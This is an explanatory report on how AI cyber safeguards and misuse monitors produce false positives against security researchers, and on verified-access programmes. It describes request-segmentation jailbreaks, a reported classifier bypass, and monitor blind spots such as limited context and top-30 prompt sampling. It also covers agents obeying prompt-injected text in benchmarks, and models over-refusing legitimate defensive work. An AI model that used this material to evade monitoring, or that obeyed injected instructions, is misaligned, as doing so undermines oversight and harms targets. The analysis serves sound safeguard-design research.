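# False positives against security researchers and verified access to AI for cyber defenders

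## Why defensive security work looks like an attack

Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use safeguards to keep their systems from helping people break into computers. These safeguards also hinder people who break into computers with permission or study unauthorised attacks. Security specialists find weaknesses in software by attacking it. To prove that a weakness is real, they often write an exploit, code that uses the weakness to make a program do something its owner never intended. This work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. During 2026, both companies built programmes that verify customers' identities and loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

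### The people concerned

The specialists who run into these safeguards do different jobs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for the scheme of that name, covers all the jobs below.

| Role | What they do | A request that could look hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Breaks into an agreed set of a client's systems, for a fee, and reports how. | An exploit for a flaw in the client's mail server |
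| Red team | Attacks an organisation with its permission, usually in the manner of a real adversary, to test whether its defences hold and its staff notice. | A phishing message that would fool an accountant |
| Vulnerability researcher | Searches software for flaws that nobody has reported and tells the maker, who can then issue a patch. | Code that makes a browser crash in a controllable way |
| Malware analyst | Takes malicious programs apart to learn what they do and how to detect them. | A readable version of a scrambled ransomware file |
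| Incident responder | Works out after a break-in how the intruders got in and what they touched, and removes them. | An explanation of a password-stealing script from an infected server |
| Bug bounty hunter | Looks for flaws, independently, in the systems of companies that invite such tests and pay for valid reports. | A way past the login page of a named website |

Malware analysts and incident responders do not attack anyone, but they paste attackers' code into conversations. A filter that looks for signs of an attack will find them in that code.

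### One request from a tester and a criminal

Suppose a hospital runs a file-transfer server with a known flaw. The administrators have put off the patch because installing it means a night of downtime and they doubt anyone could exploit the flaw. The hospital signs a contract with a testing firm that names the server, sets the dates of the test and gives a phone number to call if something breaks. The firm's tester asks a language model for a working exploit against that version of the software, because a demonstration will settle the argument about downtime. On the same day, a criminal who found the server while scanning the internet sends the model exactly the same request. He plans to encrypt the patient records and demand payment.

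The two cases differ in the owner's permission, the target and the later use. The hospital has agreed to the tester's attack, which security people call authorisation, but doesn't know about the criminal's. The tester will run the code only against the server in the contract or a copy of it in a laboratory, while the criminal will run it against any machine that responds. The tester will use the results in a report, and the criminal will use them for extortion. None of this is in the text of the request, because the permission is in a contract outside the conversation and the code hasn't been used yet. The tester could describe all of it, but the criminal could type the same description, and even a model that reads the contract cannot call the hospital to confirm it.

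Checking a tester's passport confirms her identity, but not that the hospital agreed to the test. Even if it did agree, a tester who strays onto a server outside the contract is there without permission, whatever her credentials.

In a milder example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to patch the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them. The only claim to permission is the word "my", which nobody can verify from the request alone.

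*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a demonstration that comes close to testing the hospital case experimentally. OpenAI gave several models the same prompt, which asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. The published prompt named no client, contract or machine. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and reserves for approved users, complied. Since the prompt was the same, its wording doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had already made its judgement about the user when it decided who could use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

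Wording is enough to judge a request that is clearly malicious or clearly harmless. OpenAI trains its models to refuse what it calls clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from customers it has verified. Anthropic also lets everyone use its models to review code and patch known flaws. Most of the requests in the table fall between these extremes, where wording alone doesn't settle whether a request is malicious.

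### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a safeguard treats a legitimate request, session or account as malicious, and a false negative occurs when it lets a malicious one through. Both errors weaken security. If the safeguard refuses to give the hospital's tester an exploit, she may spend two days writing one by hand, or she may file the flaw as theoretical, which delays the patch by another quarter. A false negative saves a criminal the same two days of work. An incident responder has even less time than the tester, because the intruder may still be on the network while she looks for another way to read the script.

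The harm from false positives is hard to estimate because most of the evidence comes from the developers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. In OpenAI's August announcement, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, says that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorised researchers "preserve momentum". He also says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. However, OpenAI chose to publish these comments, and they don't separate the benefit of fewer refusals from that of a more capable model.

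Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of Anthropic's strongest hacking models. Anthropic says these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026 (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). It thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The figure gives some indication of what defenders can do with a strong model when safeguards are relaxed, but it is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder everyone else, because nobody has reported how many of those flaws an ordinary customer would have found with the usual blocks in place.

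Setting any given detector to catch more attackers also makes it catch more defenders. Anthropic has chosen strict settings for its general models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the default safeguards as conservative ones "that block most cyber work" and says that the company is still working to reduce false positives for secure coding. A better detector would ease this tradeoff, but in an earlier post on expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of models of that class. It added that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge in a field with helpful and destructive uses.

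How to weigh wrongly blocking a defender against helping an attacker depends a good deal on what a blocked attacker can get elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from April 2026, argues that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools are available and that models already on the market are useful for much of their work. If so, a block hinders criminals little and mostly harms defenders, who tend to follow the product's rules. The argument is good for middling models but weaker for the strongest, which may have no available equivalent. OpenAI has acted accordingly, holding back the advanced cyber abilities of its strongest model at launch.

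### Four layers of response

Developers deal with ambiguous requests at four points.

- A model refusal is the model's own decision to decline, which it learned in training.
- A request classifier is a separate automated system that judges one request or response, with its context, and can block it or reroute it.
- Sequence monitors judge a series of messages or tool calls (the commands a model issues to other software) together, while account monitors add up signals about one user or organisation over time and can restrict its access.
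- A verified-access tier is a level of access with relaxed cyber safeguards, which the developer grants after checks on the user or organisation.

Refusals, classifiers and monitors can go wrong independently, so a defender who gets past one may still run into another. Anthropic warns even approved customers to expect some model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

Verified access adds information that the other layers lack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* summarises OpenAI's position that risk depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model. In the hospital example, checking identity and record would probably distinguish the testing firm from the criminal, but these are only indirect evidence about permission, target and use.

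### High and Critical cyber capability

How strict a developer's safeguards need to be depends on what the model could do for an attacker. OpenAI judges this using the two cyber capability thresholds in its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected systems, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

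A model is Critical if, using tools without human guidance, it can produce working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

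OpenAI has described High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as introducing unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The boundary between the levels is less sharp than their names suggest. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explained that High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds close to Critical. The remaining differences are that a Critical model could develop exploits of "all" severities, against "many" systems, and without a human.

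At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model to the public. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and the 2025 text requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Both thresholds are based on a model's capability, which is the same whoever uses it. A vulnerability researcher would like a model that can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, but OpenAI's rules require the strictest safeguards for a model with that capability.

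### How the access programmes arose in 2026

On 5 February, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. With it, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened restrictions for customers based on their identity. In the announcement, OpenAI conceded that such restrictions had historically created friction for good-faith work.

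Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April by giving a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use (Nolan, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI set out to reach far more defenders by extending Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For the highest tiers, it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

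On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with safeguards that block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. It deliberately chose a model less capable than Mythos so that it could learn from the safeguards in ordinary use before broadly releasing anything as strong as Mythos. It had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) for security professionals whose requests the safeguards would block.

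SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Daybreak, its broader cyber-defence programme, in May. On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

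In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a stronger forthcoming model. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, the first such rating, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released Astra publicly on 3 September, with its *Safety overview* (2026). At launch it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to security.

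On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and the CVP into one programme with three tiers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Defense Access is for tasks such as incident investigation and malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, and Specialized Access is for the few organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids. The original CVP relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, but every tier of the new programme includes a Mythos model. An independent researcher with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for a kind of model that only Anthropic's chosen partners could use in April.

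## How single requests are refused, blocked or rerouted

When the hospital's tester asks for an exploit, the model may refuse, or a classifier may block her request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches her. In some products a flagged request goes to a weaker model, which answers in place of the one she chose.

### Refusals and classifiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model in July, describes a two-stage classifier. A probe first screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation can continue. The probe presumably goes first because running a full language model over every message would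 be slow and expensive.

A refusal is an ordinary reply from the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 often explains what it considers problematic about a request, and a security tester can respond with more detail about her work. A block comes from outside the model, so it can stop a request even when the model would have helped.

### What the user sees

OpenAI used rerouting with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's help page for developers, classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. Users could detect this from a notice in the product or the model's name in the API logs, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). At first only an alpha version of OpenAI's command-line tool had the notice, though OpenAI promised to add it everywhere within days. Users without that version who didn't check the logs could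 mistake GPT-5.2's answer for the best that GPT-5.3-Codex could do. For a tester this is arguably worse than a refusal, because a failed exploit looks like evidence that the flaw is harmless.

OpenAI says that Codex, its coding tool, shows GPT-5.6 users a message when a request needs additional safety checks. They can wait, or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. If the answer passes the check, it continues. Otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says Codex will not silently switch models through the retry option.

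OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains when software that calls models rated High or Critical through the API gets the error code `cyber_policy`. For most customers, the code means that suspicious traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access. Customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI doesn't store, can also get it for a single suspicious request, sometimes after half the answer has arrived. These customers can't tell from the code alone whether one request failed or the whole organisation has lost access.

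Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has much stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the company notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic does the same for Fable 5.1, released in September, on most interfaces. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently across all of the company's tests of cyber capability. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 almost identical to Opus 4.8 for cyber work.

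Opus 4.8 is much less capable than Fable 5.1, so rerouting a request to it is a large step down. In one test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 successes for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran both models with safeguards off. In normal use, Opus 4.8 has its own cyber blocks, so the tester's exploit request could fail again after rerouting.

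Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's help page gives a similar assurance about its notices. Repeated flags can still lead to account restrictions.

### Prohibited and dual-use work

A classifier needs a rule about what to block. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Default for Fable 5 |
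|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, moving stolen data out of its owner's control, evading antivirus software, writing or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one machine to another inside a network | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
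| Benign use | Secure coding, patching known flaws, incident response, reverse engineering malware | Allow, though some blocks occur in error |

Anthropic prohibits some activities because it considers them far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, including antivirus evasion, but prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security professionals. In Anthropic's view, its legitimacy depends on who does it and with what authorisation.

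The boundary between high-risk and low-risk work also depends on other companies' products. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it is relaxed about flaws they can find. Anthropic could therefore consider the same request less risky after a competitor releases a better model.

The mid-2026 rules for the Opus and Sonnet models were simpler. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two categories that the company blocked by default, high-risk dual-use work and prohibited work. Customers could apply to the CVP to have the blocks on high-risk dual-use work lifted. Prohibited work, such as writing ransomware or exfiltrating data in bulk, stayed blocked even for approved customers.

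Anthropic's rules of 6 October keep some activity off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic presents this list as incomplete, and it does not include antivirus evasion or data exfiltration. Red Team Access covers imitating real adversaries, who routinely do both, but the published wording does not specify how far an approved red team can go in copying them.

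Since Opus 5, Anthropic has also let all users search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities, a common task it previously blocked. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, though it acknowledges that people can have innocent reasons for it, because attackers usually lack the source code and have to work from the compiled version. Defenders often lack it too. The hospital, for example, probably has no source code for most of the software it buys.

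### Training and thresholds

To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that break its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that concern it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated systems built to find weaknesses. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision, since these make large-scale abuse possible. This probably makes the classifiers more likely to wrongly flag penetration testers, because a tester who has Claude work through a client's network for an hour leaves a record much like these training examples.

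The developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and that ten attackers and ten defenders each send one. With a threshold of 70, it blocks seven attackers and one defender. Lowering the threshold to 50 blocks two more attackers but also three more defenders.

Anthropic knowingly blocks requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this extra strictness a "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that the false positives would frustrate users.

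Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

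The new classifier may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if its tests are right, the classifier denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere, while interrupting programmers more often.

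Opus 5, released three weeks later, suggests that changing the rule can work better than moving the threshold. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's and block far less defensive coding. Raising the threshold on the same classifier would normally let more attacks through. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to its revised policy, which allowed searches for flaws in source code and helped reduce false positives on related defensive work. Anthropic chose a wider margin again for Fable 5.1, which is more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5.

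### How earlier text spreads an error

Chat products normally send the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, because the model has no other record of it. The classifiers judge the earlier conversation too. Anthropic's classifier decides whether to block a conversation, and Vaughan says OpenAI's monitors for Codex evaluate the conversation in real time.

Suppose an incident responder pastes in a password-stealing script from a hospital's infected server, and Claude explains what it does. She later asks for a one-page summary for the hospital's board, with no technical detail. A classifier could block this request because the script is still in the conversation, and resending it would probably fail for the same reason. She may have to start a new conversation without the script, but the model would then lack the analysis she wanted summarised. OpenAI similarly advises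 users whose legitimate requests fail to try again with a narrower scope and only the necessary context. Malware analysts can't always do this, because the hostile code is often the necessary context.

Coding tools make this problem less visible. They open files automatically, so a folder of old test exploits could enter the conversation even if the user types nothing suspicious.

Developers have good reason to look beyond the latest message, because an attacker can divide a job into parts that each look harmless. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) calls this tactic request segmentation. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, used it in ten sessions and eventually obtained a working exploit in four, though a less capable model had to supply the critical steps. The safeguards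 blocked requests that stated the overall objective. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, so the test is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 itself is dangerous. It does show that one fragment of a job gives a classifier little information.

### Published error rates

Anthropic's system cards include over-refusal rates, but these do not measure how often its safeguards obstruct defenders. The company tests its models on benign prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them through the API and 0.47% on Claude's consumer site, which gives the model extra instructions. Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on the site.

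These tests cover far more than cybersecurity, and Anthropic ran them without the real-time classifiers. Fable 5 itself refused only 0.01% of benign prompts through the API, but Anthropic launched it with the largest safety margin it had ever used, so the classifiers could still have blocked many requests.

Anthropic has measured blocks on defensive coding separately. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It charts the results for several models, but in the text it says only that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each blocked "significantly" less of this traffic than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 blocked more than Opus 5.

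This is the most relevant published comparison, but it leaves out much of the work at issue. The sample contains only purely defensive sessions, so it excludes a penetration tester's exploit even if her contract authorizes it. Anthropic's rules for general users classify that exploit as high-risk dual use, so blocking it counts as a success. The language model that sorted the sessions also couldn't check what each user was authorized to do. Users who had already stopped using Claude for security work would be missing from the traffic.

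Anthropic reports that in cyber-related tests in Claude Code, its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. So the tradeoff appears in the model's training as well as in the classifiers.

OpenAI has published figures that are even further from a false-positive rate. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the main score on the general safety benchmarks is the share of answers without disallowed content, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In February, OpenAI said it expected its cyber safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic. Most traffic has nothing to do with security, so that could be true even if the safeguards interrupted most penetration testers. The Next Web gives OpenAI's completion rate for advanced cyber requests as 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard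 safeguards, but that rate doesn't separate legitimate users from malicious ones.

### Judging by intent or by content

A developer can judge requests by what users say they want to do or by what the answer would enable them to do. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security firm Irregular, argue for the second approach. They gave three leading models two prompts that differed only in their opening text. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. All three refused one prompt and complied with the other.

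Intent-based rules have a serious weakness because attackers can easily leave out an incriminating sentence or claim good intent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Stated malicious intent is still useful evidence, since few honest testers say they plan to commit a crime. Anthropic prohibits requests that state such intent in every tier, though this has little effect on criminals who are careful about what they write.

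Linder and colleagues propose rating the content of each request on five dimensions, regardless of intent. The table uses their scales to give example ratings for the incident responder's request for a readable, explained version of the password-stealing script. An expert might rate it differently.

| Dimension | What it measures | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal |
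| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is hostile | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, with about 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common |

Each developer has to set its own policy for which ratings allow a request. The strictest example policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The responder's request fails on risk, which the framework assesses by assuming that the user is hostile. A policy could allow the request if it also considered how little the answer contributes to an attack and how often defenders need such answers.

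An intent-based rule would allow the request if the responder explained that she was investigating a break-in. If she hurriedly pasted the script without comment, there would be no stated intent to assess. The rule would also help a criminal who had bought the script and wanted to adapt it, if he gave the same explanation. For malware analysis, the content-based rule seems better because it treats both alike and can reflect how much more often defenders ask.

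The content-based approach has practical difficulties. Linder and colleagues relied on experts to rate requests and did not work out how to automate the ratings, which a developer handling live traffic would need. Even the experts disagreed about some requests. The framework is also applied to each prompt in isolation, so Linder and colleagues recommend combining it with controls that analyze several prompts together.

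Small changes in a task can also move it from benign to prohibited use. Suppose the responder's script is damaged and she wants to repair it so that she can run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Her request involves both reverse engineering malware, which Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 put under benign use, and debugging malware, which they put under prohibited use.

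## How monitors judge sequences of actions and whole accounts

A harmful operation can consist of steps that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so no single request revealed the fraud. OpenAI expects the individual steps of a hacking operation to look harmless too, and therefore assesses cyber risk in its GPT-6 Astra system card at the level of a whole operation or campaign.

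Judging an operation requires a sequence monitor, which reviews a whole conversation or task, or an account monitor, which reviews a user's or organisation's recent history.

### From a log to a score

A sequence monitor judges a record of what happened. When a model works as an agent, repeatedly calling software tools to carry out a task, the record contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the commands it runs, the machines they run on and the tools' output. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by how much of this record it sees, how often it runs and how it turns what it sees into a score. The paper's monitors are mostly language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation proceeds. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the conversation, and the developer can block it or send it to a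 reviewer.

The amount of context a monitor sees matters a good deal. A command that lists the files in a folder means nothing by itself, but it means more if the folder is on a server that the agent broke into ten minutes earlier.

For Astra, OpenAI scans conversations in two stages, as Anthropic does for Opus 5. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A language model trained for the purpose then classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI also blocks some dual-use work for users without trusted access, including large-scale vulnerability research by agents and chaining several exploits into one attack.

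Long records are a problem because a language model can only read so much at once. Anthropic's solution is to summarise them in layers, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic built the system for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, where single actions reveal very little. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding an advertiser. The system works as follows:

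1. A language model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words), into a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any effects on the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative exchanges.
3. The model assigns the usage to a tier of harm, using Anthropic's descriptions and examples. It can also flag overtly harmful behaviour that the descriptions leave out.
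4. A member of staff reads the reports that the tiers single out. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether use was harmful and 98% complete enough. But even an accurate and complete summary of a penetration test describes a break-in. Sumers and colleagues also measured the harm tiers' precision (the share of flagged users whom reviewers found in violation) and recall (the share of violators the system flagged), but published neither figure.

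Apart from "known red-teamers", the most harmful use the team reports seeing was a little advertising spam. The term probably refers to people who test Claude's own safeguards, not people who test a client's network. The team could set them aside because it already knew who they were.

### What the experiments found

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In one set, an agent either carries out a harmful task through innocuous-looking steps or does something harmless. The table shows how four designs performed on that set, all running on the open-weight model Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of harmful transcripts that each design caught while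 flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC | Harmful transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% |
| The whole conversation so far, rated for the intent behind its tasks | 0.96 | 96% |
| The whole conversation so far, rated for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% |
| Passages that another model extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% |

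Monitors that used context caught far more than those that didn't, at the same limit on false alarms. But that limit allows false alarms in one in ten harmless conversations, which is more than a developer could realistically interrupt. The share of flagged users who are malicious also falls as attackers become rarer.

The monitors were much worse at flagging the right moment. For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to when it carried out its final goal. The monitor that rated the intent of the whole conversation raised its first flag inside the window in only 17% of cases, and the best design did so in 50%. Most of the misses were early flags, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Defenders take many of the same steps in real traffic, so flagging them looks like foresight only when the transcript is already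 known to be harmful.

The monitors also flagged conversations in which the model had refused to help. Pramod and colleagues rewrote the harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. With most of the models they tried, monitors designed to rate the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these. A researcher could therefore get no help and still have a flag on her record. If an account monitor counted such flags, an unnecessary refusal would make a later restriction on her account more likely.

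Another test used prompt injection, in which an email, web page or file contains hostile instructions for any agent that reads it. The agent encountered the same kind of hostile text in the harmful and harmless transcripts but obeyed it only in the harmful ones. The monitor that rated the intent of the whole conversation did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while the one that rated the agent's current action reached 0.985. A monitor that judges actions should therefore suit incident responders and malware analysts, whose conversations are full of hostile text. It would help penetration testers much less, because their agents do carry out attacks.

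Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that collects up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model read them together to decide whether to block the user. Judging prompts together rather than one at a time raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a general model. With a smaller model they had trained for detection, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic.

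Keeping only the most suspicious prompts hides evidence that a defender's work is legitimate. If a tester has sent 400 requests, the monitor sees the 30 most suspicious and none of the hundreds in which she wrote up findings or explained a patch to a client. Brown and colleagues also derived their harmful prompts from questions that Claude models had refused. A good score therefore shows that the monitor can reproduce Claude's classification of questions as harmful, but not that it can recognise a criminal.

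*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) suggests another source of error. It covers a related task, in which language models search a computer's activity logs for signs of an attack. When the models found a real attack, they explained it fairly accurately, but they also flagged a lot of benign activity. They seemed to overreact to unusual names and high volumes of activity, both of which security tools often produce.

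These experiments provide little evidence about how monitors treat authorised attackers. Pramod and colleagues had one model write the agents' side of every transcript, and they warn that their headline scores don't show that the monitors are ready to block real traffic. Neither their benchmark nor Brown and colleagues' has a category for attacks that the target's owner has agreed to.

### A penetration test in the log

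Suppose the hospital's tester has shown that the file-transfer server is vulnerable, and the hospital extends her contract to find out how far an intruder could get. She gives much of the work to an AI agent. The table shows what a monitor would see at each stage and who else might leave the same traces.

| Stage | What the log contains | Who else might do this |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searches for the hospital's public web addresses and staff | A supplier, a journalist or a job applicant |
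| Scanning | A list of the machines that respond and the software they run | The hospital's own IT staff, making an inventory |
| Exploitation | Code that makes the file-transfer server run the agent's commands | A researcher attacking a copy in a laboratory |
| Movement between machines | A login from that server to the patient database with a captured password | An intruder |
| Report | Findings, evidence and advice on repairs | Hardly anyone except a tester |

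After the first stage, the activity has many innocent explanations. By the fourth, it could only be the work of an authorized tester or a criminal. The tester's report would help to tell them apart, but it comes last, and a monitor that waited for it would let real intruders finish their attacks.

A more complete log therefore makes the tester look more like an intruder, and more so the better she does her job. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Red teams use the same catalogue to plan realistic exercises.

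More context can make a red teamer look more suspicious, but it makes an ordinary developer look less so. Suppose a developer asks for a script that checks which network connections a machine accepts. That request alone could be the start of an attack, but the rest of the log shows that the machine is her own laptop, that her web application could not connect and that she then corrected a setting. A monitor that reads the whole log should not flag her. Adding context can therefore reduce false positives overall while increasing them among red teamers, a difference that an average error rate would not show.

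Some users of Claude Code may have run into this problem in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026), a small technology site, reported that Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Others said that even simple follow-up messages failed because of something earlier in the conversation. These users' accounts don't establish whether the safeguard reacted to the whole sequence or to one message in it.

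### Permission is outside the log

The hospital's permission doesn't change any of the commands the agent runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that employees use without approval, calls authorisation "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Its example is an agent and a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections but contacts a different remote service. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both or miss both. The study's detector can separate them because it also checks which service each program contacts.

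The contract for a penetration test sets out which systems the agent may access, but even a genuine contract helps only if someone compares it with what the agent does. If the agent logs in to a machine at a neighbouring clinic that the contract doesn't cover, someone who reads the log without knowing the agreed scope won't be able to tell that the login is a violation.

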